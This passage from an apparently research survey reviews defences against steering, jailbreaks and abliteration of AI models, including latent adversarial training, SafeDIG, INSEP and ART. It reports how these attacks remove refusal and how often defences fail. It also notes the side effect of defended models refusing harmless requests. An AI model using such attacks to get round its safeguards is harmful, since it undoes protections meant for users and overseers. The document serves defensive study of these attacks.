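a′ = (1 − β)a + βâ

where a is the original activation, â is the SAE's version and β is the share taken from â. With β = 0.25, a number that is 2.0 in the original and 1.0 in the SAE's version becomes 1.75. SafeDIG's other option pushes the activation away from a reconstruction built only from harmful features.

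Xue and colleagues used prompts from I2P, the collection of real users' prompts that Kim and Ghadiyaram also used, and generated ten pictures for each. They counted a picture as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. One of their comparisons was with SAeUron, an earlier method that uses SAE features to remove unwanted concepts. They adapted it to these models.

| Model | Defence | Pictures flagged | Prompts with at least one flagged picture in ten |
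|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | None | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SAeUron, adapted | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SAeUron, adapted | 39.6% | 84.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SafeDIG | 25.7% | 55.4% |

SAeUron lowered the share of pictures that were unsafe but raised the share of prompts that produced at least one. This can happen if the unsafe pictures are spread over more prompts. Suppose two prompts out of ten give an unsafe picture every time, so 20% of pictures are unsafe and 20% of prompts produce one. If a defence changes this so that every prompt gives one unsafe picture in ten tries, only 10% of pictures are unsafe, but all the prompts produce one. The last column therefore matters more for a user willing to keep trying, and by that measure SafeDIG still failed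 on more than a third of the prompts for FLUX.

SafeDIG was trained mainly on six other categories of harm and adapted to sexual content with limited data. In that category, it cut the share of flagged pictures from 16.5% to 8.0% on FLUX and from 29.6% to 16.2% on Stable Diffusion. The comparison with SAeUron is less reliable, since a method can perform worse when other researchers adapt it to a new kind of model. Q16's accuracy is also uneven, so all the totals are approximate.

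These results again concern prompts. If a user paints a picture from features with an empty prompt, a correction in the text encoder has nothing harmful to correct. A correction in a later layer might still work, but it was trained to recognize harm from pairs of prompts, and painted activations may differ from the ones prompts produce. The audit by Shi and colleagues is more relevant to a host, and it is discouraging, because they brought back erased concepts by steering.

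### Training against disturbed activations

A developer can also disturb the model's activations during training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) repeatedly searches for a change to the activations that would produce a bad answer, then adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a good answer despite the change. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version, in which the change is meant to produce a particular harmful answer.

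Their method has an inner and an outer optimisation. Divide the model into f, which turns a request x into activations, and g, which turns the activations into an answer. Let y be a refusal, y⁻ a harmful answer, and L(…, y) a loss that is low when the model is likely to write y. The inner step keeps the model fixed and searches for the disturbance δ:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y⁻) over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε

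The outer step keeps δ fixed and updates the model:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over the model's parameters

The limit ε stops the inner step from overwhelming the model. Training on ordinary conversations at the same time helps keep the model useful.

A toy model with one activation, h, and one parameter, θ, shows how adversarial training can counter steering. The model refuses when θh is more than 1. A harmful request gives h = 1, and θ starts at 1.2, so the model refuses. With ε = 0.5, the inner step of training lowers h to 0.5, which brings θh down to 0.6, and the model complies. The outer step then raises θ to 2.2, which brings θh up to 1.1, and the model refuses again.

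But if a user steers harder than the training did, lowering h by 0.7, the result is 2.2 × 0.3 = 0.66 and the model answers. The model also now refuses a harmless request that happens to give h = 0.5, which it used to answer. A real model has thousands of numbers for telling the harmless request from the harmful one, so the conflict is less severe, but both risks remain.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B: the original, one given extra refusal training, and one given refusal training, LAT and a similar method that disturbs the model's representation of the input text.

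| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Combination with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt revised by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the answer's opening words | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for wording (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated search for wording (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
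| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The combined training lowered the model's MMLU score only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The training took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2 7B, it matched or beat a form of training against text attacks on nearly every measure, with less than a seven-hundredth of the training passes. The attack success rates may be too high, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found ways to jailbreak the trained model by hand.

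The training disturbs activations, but every attack in the table works through text. These results leave open whether the model would stay safe under steering, because the similarly trained model that Mishra and colleagues tested withstood a text attack but not steering.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested LAT against a change to activations, using Llama 2 7B and an earlier version of LAT whose disturbances do not aim at a particular answer. They found each model's refusal direction, removed it from the activations, and sent the model 520 harmful requests. The ordinary model still refused 20.4% of them, the LAT model 16.9%, and a model trained with disturbances to its input representation 38.1%.

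The gap between the ordinary model and the LAT model is small enough to be chance, but LAT clearly did not help here. This is probably because it concentrated the model's representation of refusal in fewer directions, which made refusal easier to remove. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between the LAT model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the ordinary model. The LAT model resisted better when the direction came from one of the other models, so an attacker who reuses a direction from another model would have more trouble than one who computes a new one for the LAT model.

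### A defence tested against disturbed activations

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, trained and tested against the same kind of threat. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds random disturbances at the layers where a model has proved fragile and trains the model to give its original safe response anyway. They then blend the trained parameters with the original ones, choosing a mixture that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within five percentage points of the original. The training takes only 20 steps.

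The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers when its activations were disturbed, averaged over its most fragile layer and the neighbouring layers. It also shows the models' scores in school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 32% → 18% | 39% → 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 57% → 22% | 76% → 75% |
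| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 42% → 23% | 65% → 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 29% → 9% | 91% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 40% → 19% | 41% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 35% → 28% | 82% → 79% |

All six models improved, and no other layer became as fragile as the weakest one had been. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Korznikov and colleagues broke refusals with harmless features, improved least.

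This is relevant to steering because random directions can also break refusals. The test was easy in one respect, since its disturbances resembled those used in training. A user of a steering interface, by contrast, can pick features, combine them and try again after a refusal. The test cases were also drawn from disturbances that had already produced an unsafe answer in some model, so the percentages do not measure how often an arbitrary setting would succeed.

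### Making the refusal direction harder to remove

Anyone with a model's parameters can edit them so that the model no longer writes along its refusal direction. This edit, called abliteration, has much the same effect as steering against that direction at every layer, but is permanent. Defences against abliteration are therefore evidence about one important kind of steering.

One defense is to spread the refusal signal across more words. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) does this by training models on longer refusals. Abliteration lowered the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, but the trained models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests. Before any attack, the training lowered their MMLU scores by only about 1%. After abliteration, their answers were less coherent than those of ordinary models, which is a drawback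 for the attacker. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied opening words can also weaken the attack, which fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on how an answer begins.

Another approach disguises the refusal direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random stand-ins and corrects the layers that read them. After abliteration, the refusal score was 2.16 points higher than without the defence on Llama 3 8B and 14.70 points higher on Gemma 2 9B. However, Gemma's rate of harmful output stayed about the same despite the extra refusals.

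The broadest comparison is by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. Their own defence goes after the evidence from which an attacker estimates the direction. It measures how well harmful and harmless requests separate along the refusal direction:

D = (average for harmful − average for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the averages are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, D is 4. Training that moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9 lowers D to 0.04, and the direction then barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Other terms in the training loss keep the model refusing and answering the same requests as before, so refusal has to depend on something other than that direction.

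Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edited the model's parameters, and the fifth supplied the opening words of the answer. INSEP ranked first on a combined score that also covered coherence, directness, unnecessary refusals and general knowledge.

INSEP's tests are closer to steering than jailbreak prompts are, but all of them involve attempts to remove refusal. None of them covers a user who amplifies an unrelated feature, and making one direction less distinct may do little against steering that doesn't rely on it. The training could also interfere with monitoring, because linear probes rely on the kind of difference that INSEP reduces. A host that wants both the defense and the monitoring should retrain its probes on the defended model and test them again.

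### What can the person running the model undo?

A defence that steers an open-weight model while it runs is software separate from the model's weights, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. This applies to CC-Delta, SafeDIG and an amplified refusal feature, however well they perform in tests.

A defence trained into the parameters is included in every copy of the model, but the owner of a copy can also change the parameters. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined training methods meant to survive such tampering. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

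TAR and SEAM are designed against attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues instead used simple, well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning, and the share of harmful requests answered rose from mostly below 10% to between 16 and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. They counted a request as answered if any of several variants worked, which is a fair measure when the attacker has a private copy and unlimited attempts. TAR held up better than SEAM, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Three other tamper-resistant methods were also weak against abliteration.

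Kuo and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left that of harmful fine-tuning unchanged at about 77%. When ART was combined with TAR, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and harmful fine-tuning 43%. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model began to refuse 11% of harmless requests.

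These improvements are real, but an attacker still has a good chance of success. A publisher also cannot recall undefended copies that people have already downloaded, so such training helps mainly if done before the model's first release.

The deeper problem, as Kuo and colleagues argue, is that these methods suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge behind them in place. Removing that knowledge would give steering less to bring out. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT also made removed knowledge harder to restore through further training. Removing knowledge could help with dangerous technical subjects, but it would do little about abuse or propaganda, which draw on the same general command of language that makes a model useful.
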